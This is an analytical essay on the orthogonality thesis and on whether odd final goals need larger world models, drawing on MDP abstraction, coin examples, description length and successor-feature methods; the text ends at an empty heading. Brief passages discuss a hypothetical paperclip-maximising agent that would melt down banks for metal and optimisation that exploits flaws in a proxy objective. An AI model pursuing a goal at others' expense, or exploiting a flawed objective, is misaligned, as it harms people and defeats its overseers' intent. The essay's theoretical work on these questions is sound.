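Strong orthogonality makes an exception for the tractability of the goal, and the question is whether that exception covers goal-specific concepts. The alien case suggests that a requirement belongs to the goal itself if an agent working for pay would have to meet it too. Such an agent would also need the map of the diamond. On this reading, the last step of the argument against strong orthogonality fails, because the thesis already allows for some goals needing extra concepts.

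The exception doesn't cover difficulty in keeping a goal. Arbital gives two examples of questions an agent might face in doing so: "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing this?" and "What kind of successor would want to pursue this?" If agents had special trouble with these questions for every goal except being nice to all sentient life, that would count against the thesis.

Christiano suggests that some useful algorithms might be good only at optimising an agent's sensory signals, and that redirecting them towards anything else might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources. That would be a problem for strong orthogonality, but it wouldn't support the asymmetry claim, because the agent would need those resources to pursue plain diamonds as well as patterned ones.

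Taylor's objection also holds despite the exception. Her formula for the length of an agent's description fails because reused concepts shorten the description. Goal-specific concepts fit the formula, since they only lengthen the goal's part. Arbital's wording rules out extra difficulty but not savings from reuse. Taylor can therefore be right that some combinations of intelligence and goal have shorter descriptions than the formula implies, while Yudkowsky is right that none is harder than its goal makes it.

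If so, the disagreement is smaller than it seemed. The remaining questions are how much more it takes to represent one goal than another, when both are equally easy to achieve once represented, and whether that difference affects which agents come to exist. The answers don't depend on whether we count what it takes to represent a goal as part of the goal or part of the agent.

### Trading a strange value for a strange belief

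Taylor largely accepts the alien case but objects to how it works. Most readers would find it awkward to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky lets readers keep their ordinary values and gives them a strange belief, that making paperclips will bring an enormous reward. This is possible because beliefs and values are partly interchangeable.

For a small example, suppose that an agent has to choose between making paperclips and baking bread, and that there are only two possible worlds, one where the alien pays and one where it doesn't. Here are two agents with different beliefs and different values:

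| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alien pays | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of making paperclips if it pays | 18 | 9 |
| Value of making paperclips if it doesn't | 0 | 0 |
| Value of baking bread if it pays | 6 | 3 |
| Value of baking bread if it doesn't | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value of making paperclips | 9 | 6 |
| Expected value of baking bread | 6 | 4 |

The first agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely. The second thinks the alien is twice as likely to pay as not, but places half as much value as the first agent on everything that happens in the world where it pays. The second agent's expected values for making paperclips and for baking bread are therefore both two-thirds of the first agent's, so both agents make paperclips. They would also agree if they found out whether the alien pays, because each would then make paperclips if it does and bake bread if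 it doesn't. You couldn't tell from their choices which agent was which. Taylor adds that one could describe all agents as having the same utility function and differing only in their beliefs about it.

Taylor uses this against strong orthogonality. Intelligence obviously affects what an agent believes, so if we can redescribe beliefs as values, it is doubtful that values are independent of intelligence. She considers this argument weaker than another of hers, and notes that someone could reply that only some beliefs change with intelligence, while the rest stay as fixed as values.

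She also points out that people working for the alien would change their plans as they became more intelligent, because they would revise their views about which aliens keep promises. To make the case more like a final goal, she would put the payment in the far future, or perhaps in another universe. Even then, she expects people's beliefs about the payment to change as they think more.

This does little to support or undermine the asymmetry claim, because exchanging beliefs for values doesn't change the possible worlds or outcomes. Both agents in the table need the concepts of a paperclip, bread and payment. Similarly, an agent that believed someone would reward it for the pattern in a diamond would need the concept of that pattern just as much as an agent that wanted the pattern for its own sake.

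However, the exchange can make an agent more complicated. The first agent values bread at 6 whatever the alien does, while the second values it at 3 or 6 depending on what the alien does, so the second takes longer to describe even though both make the same choices. Beliefs and values also have different roles. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* says that in a decision tree, beliefs go with what other agents might do and values go with the agent's own choice. Taylor's exchange is a good reason to be careful about inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, but it doesn't show that every way of dividing the agent into beliefs and values is equally simple.

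### Building for one goal and switching between goals

The alien case works best for an agent that can take on any job, and Millidge thinks such agents are inefficient. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, he distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means we can build an agent for any given goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. An agent that anyone can hire for anything has the second kind. It can't reduce its planning by learning ready-made responses for one job, because those may be very bad for the next. Millidge describes a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with humans and deep learning systems somewhere in the middle.

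The claim that an agent can pursue any goal for its own sake if it could pursue that goal for pay therefore implies nothing about narrow agents, which can't work for pay. They are not counterexamples to the thesis either, because developers can train a narrow agent for an odd goal from the start.

Millidge's point that keeping information for other goals uses resources weakens the inference from passwords to arbitrary targets. An agent can avoid much of this use by collecting information only when it needs it, as the hotel guest does with the door code. But this won't work if its senses have already filtered out the relevant distinctions.

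Another reader suggested that foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, have limited flexibility. On this view, they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, roughly any goal a human might have. Passwords and tax rules are well within that range, but the pattern of heavy atoms in one diamond may not be. An agent's skill with the arbitrary targets of human life is therefore only limited evidence that it could handle much stranger ones.

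### Whether means and final goals differ in kind

Wentworth and Lorell argue that instrumental goals are a different kind of thing from final goals. Suppose the only thing you want is to bake one chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, you don't mind. But if you first have to go out for cocoa powder and you smash the eggs in your hurry, you do mind, because you need them for the cake. Fetching the cocoa, unlike baking the cake, comes with unstated conditions about not getting in the way of your other subgoals.

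A restaurant has more of these conditions. A chef who cares only about the restaurant's success doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so the chef has reason not to waste ingredients or ruin tools. The chef also shares the kitchen with other chefs, who need to know where to find the eggs.

Wentworth and Lorell are mainly interested in safety, and suggest building an AI that has only goals of this kind, in the hope that it would naturally avoid obstructing other agents. The distinction also matters for the alien case. Someone who makes paperclips for money will not melt down banks for metal, whereas an agent that wants nothing but paperclips might. The two are solving slightly different problems, so being good at one does not strictly guarantee being good at the other.

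It doesn't follow that final goals are harder to represent. You could turn fetching cocoa into a final goal by removing the conditions, which would make the goal simpler. One reader of the post also doubted that there are two kinds of goal. This reader pictures goals as points, with an arrow from each goal to any goal it serves, so a final goal is just a point with no outgoing arrow.

Replying to another comment, Wentworth says he hopes that roughly the same conditions will turn up for many different final goals. Agents with different final goals would then share conditions on their subgoals, but not necessarily the subgoals themselves. One commenter repeatedly split their own instrumental goals into smaller ones to see whether these looked like natural abstractions. The smaller goals didn't, which is what the examples of passwords and barcodes would suggest, although the commenter did not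 consider this much evidence.

The distinction does help the asymmetry claim in one respect. If you are wrong about what counts as cocoa powder, the cake will go wrong and you will find out. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that the value of a means depends on what happens later, while final value usually does not. So an agent has no further goal against which to discover that its idea of its final goal was vague or mistaken. An agent that makes paperclips for the alien can leave the doubtful cases to the alien, who will either pay or not, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to have its own standard. If the goal is a natural one, the concept the agent already has will settle most cases, but if it is non-natural, the agent may have to store much more of the standard itself.

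An agent could avoid some of this with a final goal that refers to something outside itself. Christiano's example is an agent that wants whatever is in "the envelope over there". A very complex goal could then take up little room in the agent's mind. But Christiano points out that even this simple reference could be longer than the simplest goals, which would still leave the agent slightly less efficient.

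## How much a goal adds to the smallest adequate model

How much more it takes to represent one goal than another depends on the measure. One measure, from reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards), is the number of situations an agent must tell apart to predict how well it will do. Another, from information theory, is the number of bits needed to describe the agent. A goal can be large by one measure and small by the other.

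### Grouping states

The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define it by five things:

- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions
- the probability of moving from any state to any other after a given action
- the reward for taking a given action in a given state
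- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones

An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The reward function stands in for the final goal.

A state abstraction groups states and treats all the states in a group as the same. For example, *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) suggests that an agent in a room full of dirty dishes could ignore the wallpaper and group together all the views in which the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty.

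Ignoring the wallpaper is safe because it affects neither the reward nor what happens next. Bisimulation makes this condition exact. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) takes its definition from Givan, Dean and Greig (2003). Two states s₁ and s₂ can share a group only if, for every action a:

1. R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), so they earn the same reward.
2. P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G, so they have the same chance of leading into each group.

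P(G | s, a) is the total probability of moving from s to any state in G after action a. The second condition is about groups rather than individual states, so an agent that knows which group it is in never needs to know its exact state.

Many groupings meet both conditions, including the one that puts every state in its own group. Exactly one has the fewest groups, and it gives the smallest model that still correctly predicts the rewards of any course of action. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) presents an algorithm for finding it, adapted from a method for shrinking simple automata. The algorithm first groups states that earn the same reward, then repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in how likely they are to move into some group. When there is nothing left to split, the result is the coarsest grouping that meets both conditions.

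The procedure starts from the reward. If every state earned the same reward, one group would be enough and the agent would need no concepts. So in this framework, natural goals need concepts just as odd ones do. To test the asymmetry claim, we have to compare the groups a goal requires with the groups an agent would need anyway.

### Ten coins

Suppose ten coins lie in a row, with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements of heads and tails. An agent can see every coin but has only two actions. "Raise" turns over a randomly chosen tail, and "lower" turns over a randomly chosen head. If there is no such coin, nothing happens. At each step the agent earns a reward that depends on the current arrangement.

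First, suppose the reward is the number of heads. The agent needs 11 groups, one for each number from 0 to 10, because there are 11 different rewards. These groups are enough because, for example, raising from any arrangement with four heads leads to one with five. The number of heads is also the closest thing this small world has to a natural abstraction, because it is what the agent's actions predictably change.

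Now suppose the agent earns 1 when the number of heads is prime (2, 3, 5 or 7) and nothing otherwise. The same 11 groups are enough, and all of them are needed even though there are only two levels of reward. The splitting procedure goes from 2 groups to 7 and then to 11. For instance, one head and four heads both earn nothing, but lowering takes the agent from four heads to three, which earns 1, and from one head to none, which earns nothing. This recombined goal needs the same model as the ordinary one, and the two goals differ only in the rule that assigns rewards to groups.

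In the next example, five of the ten coins have a red dot, and the agent is rewarded when all five show heads. The total number of heads is no longer enough, because five heads could include all of the dotted coins or none of them. The agent needs the number of heads among the dotted coins (i) and the number among the plain ones (j). Each runs from 0 to 5, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 groups. The plain coins matter even though they don't count toward the reward, because a raise turns over a dotted coin with probability (5 − i)/(10 − i − j), which depends on how many plain coins show tails.

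No two of the 36 groups can be merged. When all five dotted coins show heads, lowering spoils the arrangement with probability 5/(5 + j), which differs for each j, so those six groups are distinct. Each group with four dotted heads can reach a different one of those six with a single raise, so these groups are distinct too. The same reasoning applies in turn to the groups with fewer dotted heads.

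Finally, if all 1,024 arrangements earn different rewards, no two of them can share a group, and the agent needs 1,024.

An agent that already counts heads for other purposes needs no extra groups for the prime goal, 25 for the dotted goal and 1,013 for the last goal. These numbers depend on what the other purposes are. An agent that had to be ready to work for *any* choice of five dotted coins would already need all 1,024 groups, so none of these goals would add any.

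### Acting well takes less than predicting everything

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes bisimulation as the strictest way of grouping states in the classification by Li, Walsh and Littman (2006). An agent that only has to choose good actions can often ignore differences that bisimulation preserves.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the five kinds in that classification. They differ in what a grouping must preserve:

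- the rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups, as in bisimulation
- the value of each action under every policy
- the value of each action under the optimal policy
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

With any of the first four, an agent that plans in the smaller model finds a policy that is also optimal in the original. If the grouping preserves only the best action, planning can fail.

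The prime goal is an example of this failure. The agent has to act at every step, and it does best by reaching two or three heads and then alternating between them, since both numbers are prime. The optimal policy is to raise when there are two heads or fewer and lower when there are three or more, which requires only two groups. But suppose the agent had only those two groups and tried to work out the policy by giving each group the average reward of its arrangements. Of the 56 arrangements with at most two heads, 45 have exactly two, so the agent would estimate a reward of about 0.80 per step for that group, compared with about 0.51 for the other. Lowering would appear to keep it in the better group for ever, so it would lower every time, end up with no heads and get no reward.

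Two groups are therefore enough for an agent that already knows the policy but not for one that has to plan. The difference matters for the orthogonality thesis, which is about agents that can work out how to achieve their goals.

For several of the other rewards, the agent can follow the best policy without looking at the coins. If turning a coin from tails to heads never reduces the reward, the agent should always raise, because lowering only adds another tail to turn back later. This applies to the rewards based on the number of heads and on the dotted coins. It also applies to a stranger reward, the ten-digit binary number formed by reading heads as 1 and tails as 0.

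| Reward | Groups in the exact model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 11 | Always raise |
| 1 if the number of heads is prime | 11 | Raise at two heads or fewer, otherwise lower |
| 1 if the five dotted coins are all heads | 36 | Always raise |
| The coins read as a binary number | 1,024 | Always raise |
| A random number for each arrangement | 1,024 | Usually depends on the arrangement |

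The 25 extra groups for the dotted coins let the agent predict its rewards more accurately, but they give it no extra control. It could have worked out the right policy with the 11 groups alone. In a random arrangement, the chance that all five dotted coins are heads is 2/9 with eight heads, 1/2 with nine and 1 with ten. An agent that knew only these averages would also raise every time.

Even when the exact arrangement matters, these actions limit what the agent can do with it. Suppose the agent wants one particular arrangement with five heads. Even if only one coin is wrong, the right action has only a one-in-six chance of picking that coin.

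### When the agent can choose its coin

If the agent instead has ten actions, each of which turns over a different coin, it can produce any arrangement in at most ten moves, so a detailed model becomes worth having.

The number of groups changes too, and the odder goal now needs fewer. The agent can ignore the plain coins if it has the dotted goal, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 groups, but it needs all 1,024 if its goal is the number of heads. Turning over the third coin adds a head in some arrangements and removes one in others, so the same action can now have different effects on two arrangements with the same number of heads.

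That result looks absurd, since an agent that wants heads only has to find a tail and turn it over. It arises because bisimulation compares actions by their labels. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, points out that the same behaviour often needs a different label in a different context. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" is a command to the right leg on one step and to the left leg on the next. Grouping actions along with states solves the problem, because "turn over some tail" then counts as one action. The number of heads then needs 11 groups again, and the dotted goal needs only 6, one for each possible number of dotted heads.

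So with the same coins and goals, the agent with two clumsy actions needs more than three times as many groups for the dotted goal as for the plain one, while the agent that can choose its coin needs about half as many. This is a problem for any version of the asymmetry claim that treats the burden as a property of the goal alone. A defender could answer that highly capable agents will all acquire much the same wide range of actions, and that the comparison should assume those actions, but the claim would then still be about goals and abilities together.

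### Models that are nearly right

Abel and colleagues, whose definition of an MDP appears above, note that often no two situations are exactly alike, so an agent that grouped only identical ones would group hardly anything. Abel and colleagues study what happens if it groups similar ones instead. If the values of each action under the optimal policy differ by at most ε within a group, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the policy the agent finds loses at most

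2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible one. When γ is 0.9 this is 200ε. The highest total the agent could possibly earn is then 10, so the guarantee is worthless unless ε is below 0.05. It is a worst-case guarantee, though, and the real loss can be much smaller.

Allowing approximation can greatly shrink the model needed for a goal that is only partly about fine detail. Suppose 99 per cent of the available reward depends on the number of heads and 1 per cent on the exact arrangement. An exact model could need all 1,024 groups, but an agent that used 11 groups and ignored the arrangement would lose at most 1 per cent of the highest possible total. Ignoring detail loses a large share of the reward only if the goal gives that detail a lot of weight.

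Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest model within a given tolerance is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. An agent may therefore have to use a larger model than its goal requires, and this is also true of agents with ordinary goals.

An agent can adjust its model's level of detail as it learns. Rosas proves that an agent's error in estimating the value of states is at most the sum of two terms, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. One term comes from incomplete learning within the current model, and the other from the model's coarseness. He suggests starting with a coarse model and refining it once the first term has shrunk to the size of the second. In tests on small standard problems, agents did nearly as well as possible while discarding much of the information about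 states and actions.

*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) makes the right level of detail also depend on the agent's memory and time horizon. Roughly, the agent can merge two histories if no agent within those limits could tell them apart. On this approach, a detail too fine for an agent to detect would not enlarge its model, but the agent also couldn't do much to achieve a goal that depended on that detail.

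### Counting bits instead of groups

The second measure, description length, is the one Taylor uses when she reads strong orthogonality as a sum, with the agent about as long as its intelligence plus its goal. To allow for code that the two share, we can measure the goal *given* the rest of the agent. Let M be the agent's world model and planner, let G be its goal, and let L(G | M) be the length of the shortest program that produces G when it has M to draw on. Then

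L(M and G together) ≈ L(M) + L(G | M)

with an error that grows only as the logarithm of the lengths involved. The saving from reuse is L(G) − L(G | M). Since a program can always ignore M, L(G | M) is never more than slightly longer than L(G). Taylor's sum is therefore close to an upper limit, and goals differ in how far below it they bring the agent.

Suppose M already counts heads. Any rule for which numbers of heads are good can be stored in at most 11 bits, one for each number from 0 to 10. An agent could store the prime goal as 00110101000 without needing the concept of a prime number. With a million coins, the list would be longer than a definition of "prime", so the agent would do better to store the definition. For the dotted goal, the agent has to store which five coins count. There are 252 possibilities, so this takes 8 bits, plus a little code to use them.

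For goals that depend on the whole arrangement, the number of groups is a poor guide to length. Reading the coins as a binary number gives 1,024 different rewards, but the rule takes one line of code. An arbitrary ranking of the same 1,024 arrangements takes about 8,800 bits, or just over a kilobyte. Fewer than one in a thousand rankings have a pattern that would shorten this by even a dozen bits, whatever the programming language.

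The pixel game from *Abstractions are not Natural* gives a similar result. Instead of 36 separate instructions or concepts such as "top half", the agent could use the same code for every pixel, moving the cursor along the rows, comparing each pixel with a stored picture of the target and flipping it if they differ. The picture takes one bit per pixel, so for any target pattern p

L(agent with target p) ≤ L(shared code) + 36 + a constant

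Thirty-six bits is less than five characters of ordinary text. There are about 69 billion possible patterns, and most of them can't be compressed at all, so a random scatter of black pixels takes about 36 bits to store. A tidy pattern such as "top half black" can save only part of that, because the agent still has to store the definition of "top half". Untidy patterns also take no longer to make, since the agent can complete any pattern in 35 moves and at most 36 flips, and it has a million time steps.

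The 36-bit limit depends on the score being a sum over separate pixels. Storing a rule that labels whole boards good or bad, with no pattern, would take one bit for each of the 2³⁶ boards, or about 8.6 gigabytes. An agent could still get a perfect score with 36 bits, because it can produce any board and only has to remember one good one. But it would have the same weakness as the coin player with two groups: if a pixel jammed and made the remembered board impossible, it would not know which other board to make. An agent that can cope with such surprises needs the scoring rule itself, or at least a good part of it.

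### When the burden becomes prohibitive

These differences grow quickly as coins are added. With 100 coins, counting heads takes 101 groups. Five dotted coins take 6 × 96 = 576 groups, and 50 dotted coins take 51 × 51 = 2,601. Telling every arrangement apart takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the number of states a robot must consider to pick up and place objects also grows exponentially with the number of objects.

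But a huge number of groups isn't always a problem. An agent needs only 100 bits to remember which of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements it is looking at, compared with 7 for the number of heads. It can also plan without listing all the arrangements if it can describe them by separate variables and deal with these one at a time. Dean and Givan designed their algorithm to work on descriptions of this kind without writing out every state. An agent that wanted a particular pattern of 100 heads and tails, and could choose which coin to change, could go along the row and correct each coin that was wrong.

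The agent that wants the heavier carbon atoms in a diamond to form a pattern is in a similar position. About one carbon atom in 90 is of the heavier kind, so a full map of a one-carat stone would take roughly 10²⁰ bytes, or a hundred million one-terabyte drives. If the target pattern were equally irregular, storing the goal would take about as much space again. But a simple goal, such as having all the heavy atoms in one half of the stone, would fit in a sentence. The agent could also map and rearrange the stone one small region at a time, forgetting the details of each as it went. The work would still be enormous, but would grow in proportion to the number of atoms rather than exponentially.

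Recombined goals, such as the prime goal or the preferences of Parfit's man, add little to the model because they need only a scoring rule for groups the agent already has. Goals about a few extra distinctions, such as the dots, can enlarge the model used for planning, but usually by a manageable factor. If a goal depends on many details that the agent can handle separately, the model grows with the number of details. An irregular target may take more memory than the agent has.

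The burden becomes prohibitive much sooner when the score depends on all the details jointly and no short rule or partial success can guide the search. For 100 coins, an arbitrary rule of this kind would take about 10³⁰ bits to store. A short rule can make planning just as hard. Yudkowsky's goal about the hash of the universe takes only a few lines to state, but an agent pursuing it cannot tell whether it is getting closer. These are the largest burdens, but they are weak evidence against strong orthogonality because an agent hired to pursue the same goal would face them too.

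## Agents that use one learned representation for many goals

An agent that builds the smallest model for its current goal may have to start again when the goal changes. Researchers in reinforcement learning have therefore tried to build agents that explore an environment once, without any reward, and can then pursue whatever goal someone sets. Such an agent has to use one representation of limited size for every goal. If the asymmetry claim is right, the goals it serves badly should mostly be non-natural ones.

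### Successor features

The simplest method starts from features, which are numbers that describe each state. A fruit-picking robot, for example, might record how many apples and how many pears it has just picked. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s) = z₁φ₁(s) + z₂φ₂(s) + … = z · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features and z is the list of weights. The weights contain everything there is to know about the goal. The successor features of an action are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows some policy:

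ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], starting in state s with action a

The total of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the totals, so the value of the action is z · ψ(s, a). The agent learns ψ once. To evaluate the same policy for a new goal, it only changes the weights and multiplies again, without relearning what its actions lead to.

Suppose the robot is at a fork and γ is 0.9. If it goes left, it picks ten apples on the next step and nothing afterwards, so its successor features are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for apples and 0 for pears. If it goes right, it picks two apples on the next step and ten pears on the step after, so its successor features are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for apples and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for pears.

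| Value of an apple | Value of a pear | Going left | Going right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9.9 | Right |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 5.85 | Left |
| −1 | 1 | −9 | 6.3 | Right |

This robot has nothing left to decide after the fork. Usually the best later actions also depend on the goal, so agents learn a policy, with its own successor features, for each list of weights z. That policy takes the action with the highest z · ψ(s, a, z). According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), if a reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy for those weights is optimal.

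A goal can be outside the span without being about fine detail. For example, a robot might get a point for each step on which it picks an odd number of apples. One path offers ten apples on the next step, and another offers one apple on every step from then on. Both have a successor feature of 9 for apples, but the first path is worth nothing to this robot and the second is worth 9. Adding a feature that is 1 when the number of apples is odd would solve the problem, and the robot can work out that feature from the apples it already counts. This recombined goal needs an extra feature only because the method combines features by adding them.

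When a reward is outside the span, the usual approach is to pursue the nearest goal inside it. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, gives the weights as

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[rφ]

where the averages run over the agent's recorded experience. This is ordinary linear regression of the reward on the features. According to *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025), the approach is the best one on average if rewards are white noise, roughly an independent random number for each state. The part of the reward inside the span then gives no clue about the rest.

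### How forward-backward representations turn a goal into a vector

Successor features leave open where the features come from. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a method that learns them from the environment. For a given policy, let M(s, a, s′, a′) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent will be in state s′ and take action a′, if it starts in state s with action a. The value of any reward is then a sum:

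Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′, a′) r(s′, a′)

Since M doesn't depend on the reward, the agent can learn it before it has a goal. A full table of M would be enormous, so the method approximates it as follows:

1. The agent learns two functions, F and B, each of which produces a list of d numbers. F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go from here under the policy for z, and B(s′, a′) describes how to get to a particular place. Training adjusts them until F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) is close to M(s, a, s′, a′), divided by how common the pair (s′, a′) is in the agent's experience.
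2. When someone sets a goal r, the agent averages r(s, a)B(s, a) over its recorded experience. The result is a vector z, again of d numbers.
3. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z.

If the match with M is exact, F(s, a, z) · z is the true value of taking action a in state s and then following this policy. The policy always takes the action with the highest value, so changing a single choice would not improve it. In a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal if no such change would improve it.

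The vector for reaching a particular place is B for that place. To avoid a place, the agent subtracts a multiple of its vector, and to reach the nearer of two places, it adds their vectors. Touati and Ollivier tried these combinations in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, and the agents succeeded without further training. These goals are combinations of places the agent already represents. An agent trained only to reach single targets could not have switched to these goals.

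Since every goal becomes a vector of the same length, an odd goal takes up no more memory than an ordinary one. But the agent would pursue the odd goal less accurately.

### How many numbers the agent needs

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact representation exists if d is at least the number of states multiplied by the number of actions. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that no smaller d is enough. If the agent can turn over any one of the ten coins from the previous section or do nothing, there are 1,024 arrangements and 11 actions, so an exact representation needs vectors of at least 11,264 numbers. In a continuous environment the vectors would have to be infinitely long, so no neural network could represent F and B exactly.

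Zheng and colleagues show that with a smaller d, there are always some rewards for which the agent's value estimates can be wrong by any amount. For rewards that F and B fit well, Touati and Ollivier show that the agent's loss is limited. If the average error in matching M is at most ε from every starting point, the agent loses at most 3ε / (1 − γ) times the largest reward. For γ = 0.9, that is 30ε times the largest reward.

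An agent that has to serve only some goals may need far fewer numbers than one that has to serve them all. Touati and Ollivier give an example that amounts to a ring of rooms in which the agent can move left, move right or stay put. With 1,000 rooms, an exact representation for all rewards takes 3,000 numbers, but two are enough if the agent only has to reach one room at a time. If the rooms are placed around a clock face, B can be the two coordinates of the target room and F the coordinates of the room that an action leads to. The product of F and B is largest when the two rooms are closest, so the agent always moves towards its target. But Touati and Ollivier could not show that training would find this solution.

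The agent can also save space by learning B only for what the rewards will depend on, if someone knows that in advance. If every reward for the ten coins depends only on the number of heads, 11 numbers are enough to handle them all exactly, including the reward for a prime number of heads. So an agent with a natural summary can serve any recombined goal about that summary, provided it does more than take weighted sums of a few features.

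### Which rewards the agent loses first

If B has too few numbers, the agent loses part of most rewards and treats any reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. Touati and Ollivier expected training to keep large-scale patterns and blur local detail, because after many steps the agent's exact starting position in a room hardly matters, though which room it started in may still matter. A limited approximation of M therefore does best by distinguishing between rooms before distinguishing between positions within a room.

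In a small maze with four rooms, the agent's estimates of value peaked sharply at the goal when it used vectors of 75 numbers. With 25 numbers, the peak spread over the neighbouring squares, and the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

Ollivier later worked out which features would be best on average for three kinds of random goal: a random number for every state and action, a single target in a random place, and rewards and penalties scattered at random. For all three, the best features are the rewards for which the agent's choice of action makes the most difference, relative to the size of the reward. In a deterministic environment, an agent that cares about the distant future should keep large-scale patterns. An agent that cares only about the next moment should keep fine detail, because it has to compare what different actions would earn in the same state.

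This result gives some support to the idea of natural abstractions. None of the three kinds of random goal favours smooth rewards, yet a patient agent does best with large-scale features. The structure of the environment makes these features best, whereas in Harwood's pixel game only the scoring rule could do so. The result is approximate and applies to agents that stay close to a reference policy, and Ollivier does not provide an algorithm for learning the best features.

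A small average error can also hide large errors in some states. In *The Plan*, Wentworth points out that if an agent's stated objective is within ε of the true one everywhere, the best outcome by the stated objective is within 2ε of the best possible. Serious failures occur where the approximation breaks down completely, and he warns that optimisation tends to lead directly to such states. Linear regression doesn't rule out these failures, because it keeps the error small only on average, over states the agent has already visited.

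### Whether these are the non-natural goals

Blurring affects many goals that depend on fine detail, as we would expect if the asymmetry claim were true. But it also affects ordinary goals that require precision, such as threading a needle, and it can leave very odd goals unaffected if their rewards vary smoothly.

Suppose an agent with ten coins chooses at random among eleven equally likely actions, which are turning over any one of the coins or doing nothing. On average, each action reduces any excess of heads over tails to 9/11 of its previous size. The same is true of the excess of matches over mismatches for any target pattern, such as heads on certain coins and tails on the rest. A representation that prioritises the features that change most slowly would therefore not favour "many heads" over the other 1,023 patterns. Ten features, one for each coin, would serve all of these goals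 equally well, as long as the score is the number of coins that match.

Suppose the agent wants an even number of heads. This property changes on ten out of eleven random moves, more often than any other property of the coins, so it would be the last to get a feature of its own. Yet an agent that counts heads can easily tell whether the number is even, and has to turn over at most one coin to make it even.

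The pattern of heavy atoms in a diamond hardly changes, so it would not be excluded for changing too quickly. Ollivier's criterion would still exclude it if nothing the agent has ever done could move an atom, because the agent's actions would then make no difference to the pattern and a feature for it would be wasted. The agent might need that feature once it acquires suitable instruments. These methods therefore sort goals by how quickly things change and how much the agent can control them, which overlaps with the distinction between natural and non-natural goals but is not the same.

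### Scores on new tasks

Researchers call an agent's performance "zero-shot" if its networks get no further training after it is given the goal. In forward-backward training, F depends on the agent's policies and the policies depend on F, which causes a problem. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by learning the representation for one fixed policy and then improving on that policy once for each new goal. In small test problems, their version came about 100,000 times closer to the representation it was meant to learn than the original method did. Across ten simulated control environments, two of them based on images, it improved zero-shot performance by 24 per cent on average. We can't tell from that average whether unusual goals gained more or less than ordinary ones.

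*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) compares forward-backward agents in detail with agents trained for a single task. The paper improves how forward-backward agents learn from fixed sets of recorded behaviour. It also adds auto-regressive features. With these, the agent first uses coarse features to find roughly where the rewards are, and then finer features suited to that area. The table shows each method's total score across nine standard datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking. IQL and XQL are established methods that train a separate agent for each task.

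| Method | Training uses the task's reward | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| XQL | Yes | 752.9 |
| IQL | Yes | 692.6 |
| Original forward-backward method | No | About 201 |
| With improved learning from recorded behaviour | No | 696.2 |
| With auto-regressive features as well | No | 719.5 |

An agent that learned without rewards came close to agents trained for each task, at least at moving around. It did less well in a simulated kitchen, where its best version scored 52.5 and 53.5 on two datasets, compared with 73.7 and 62.5 for XQL.

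In the test closest to a fine-detail goal, a simulated robot arm had to bring its gripper to an exact position. With vectors of 128 numbers, the improvements in learning from recorded behaviour more than doubled the original method's score, and auto-regressive features added about another 15 per cent. An agent can therefore recover some precision by forming detailed features only where the goal requires them. Cetin and colleagues were surprised that the gain was not larger, since auto-regressive features can represent a much wider range of goals. They suggest that limited exploration or simple environments may have held the agents back more than the representation did.

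Cetin and colleagues scored their agents on tasks that people would recognise, such as walking, flipping over and reaching for a point. They did not test rewards that varied randomly from state to state. They do mention a 2024 method by Frans and colleagues, but it uses randomly generated rewards, including the outputs of random neural networks, to train agents. To test the asymmetry claim directly, researchers could shuffle an ordinary reward's values among the states and compare how well the same agent pursues the original and shuffled versions. They would also have to work out the best possible score for each version, because a shuffled reward may be harder for any agent to earn.

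### What competence at many goals implies

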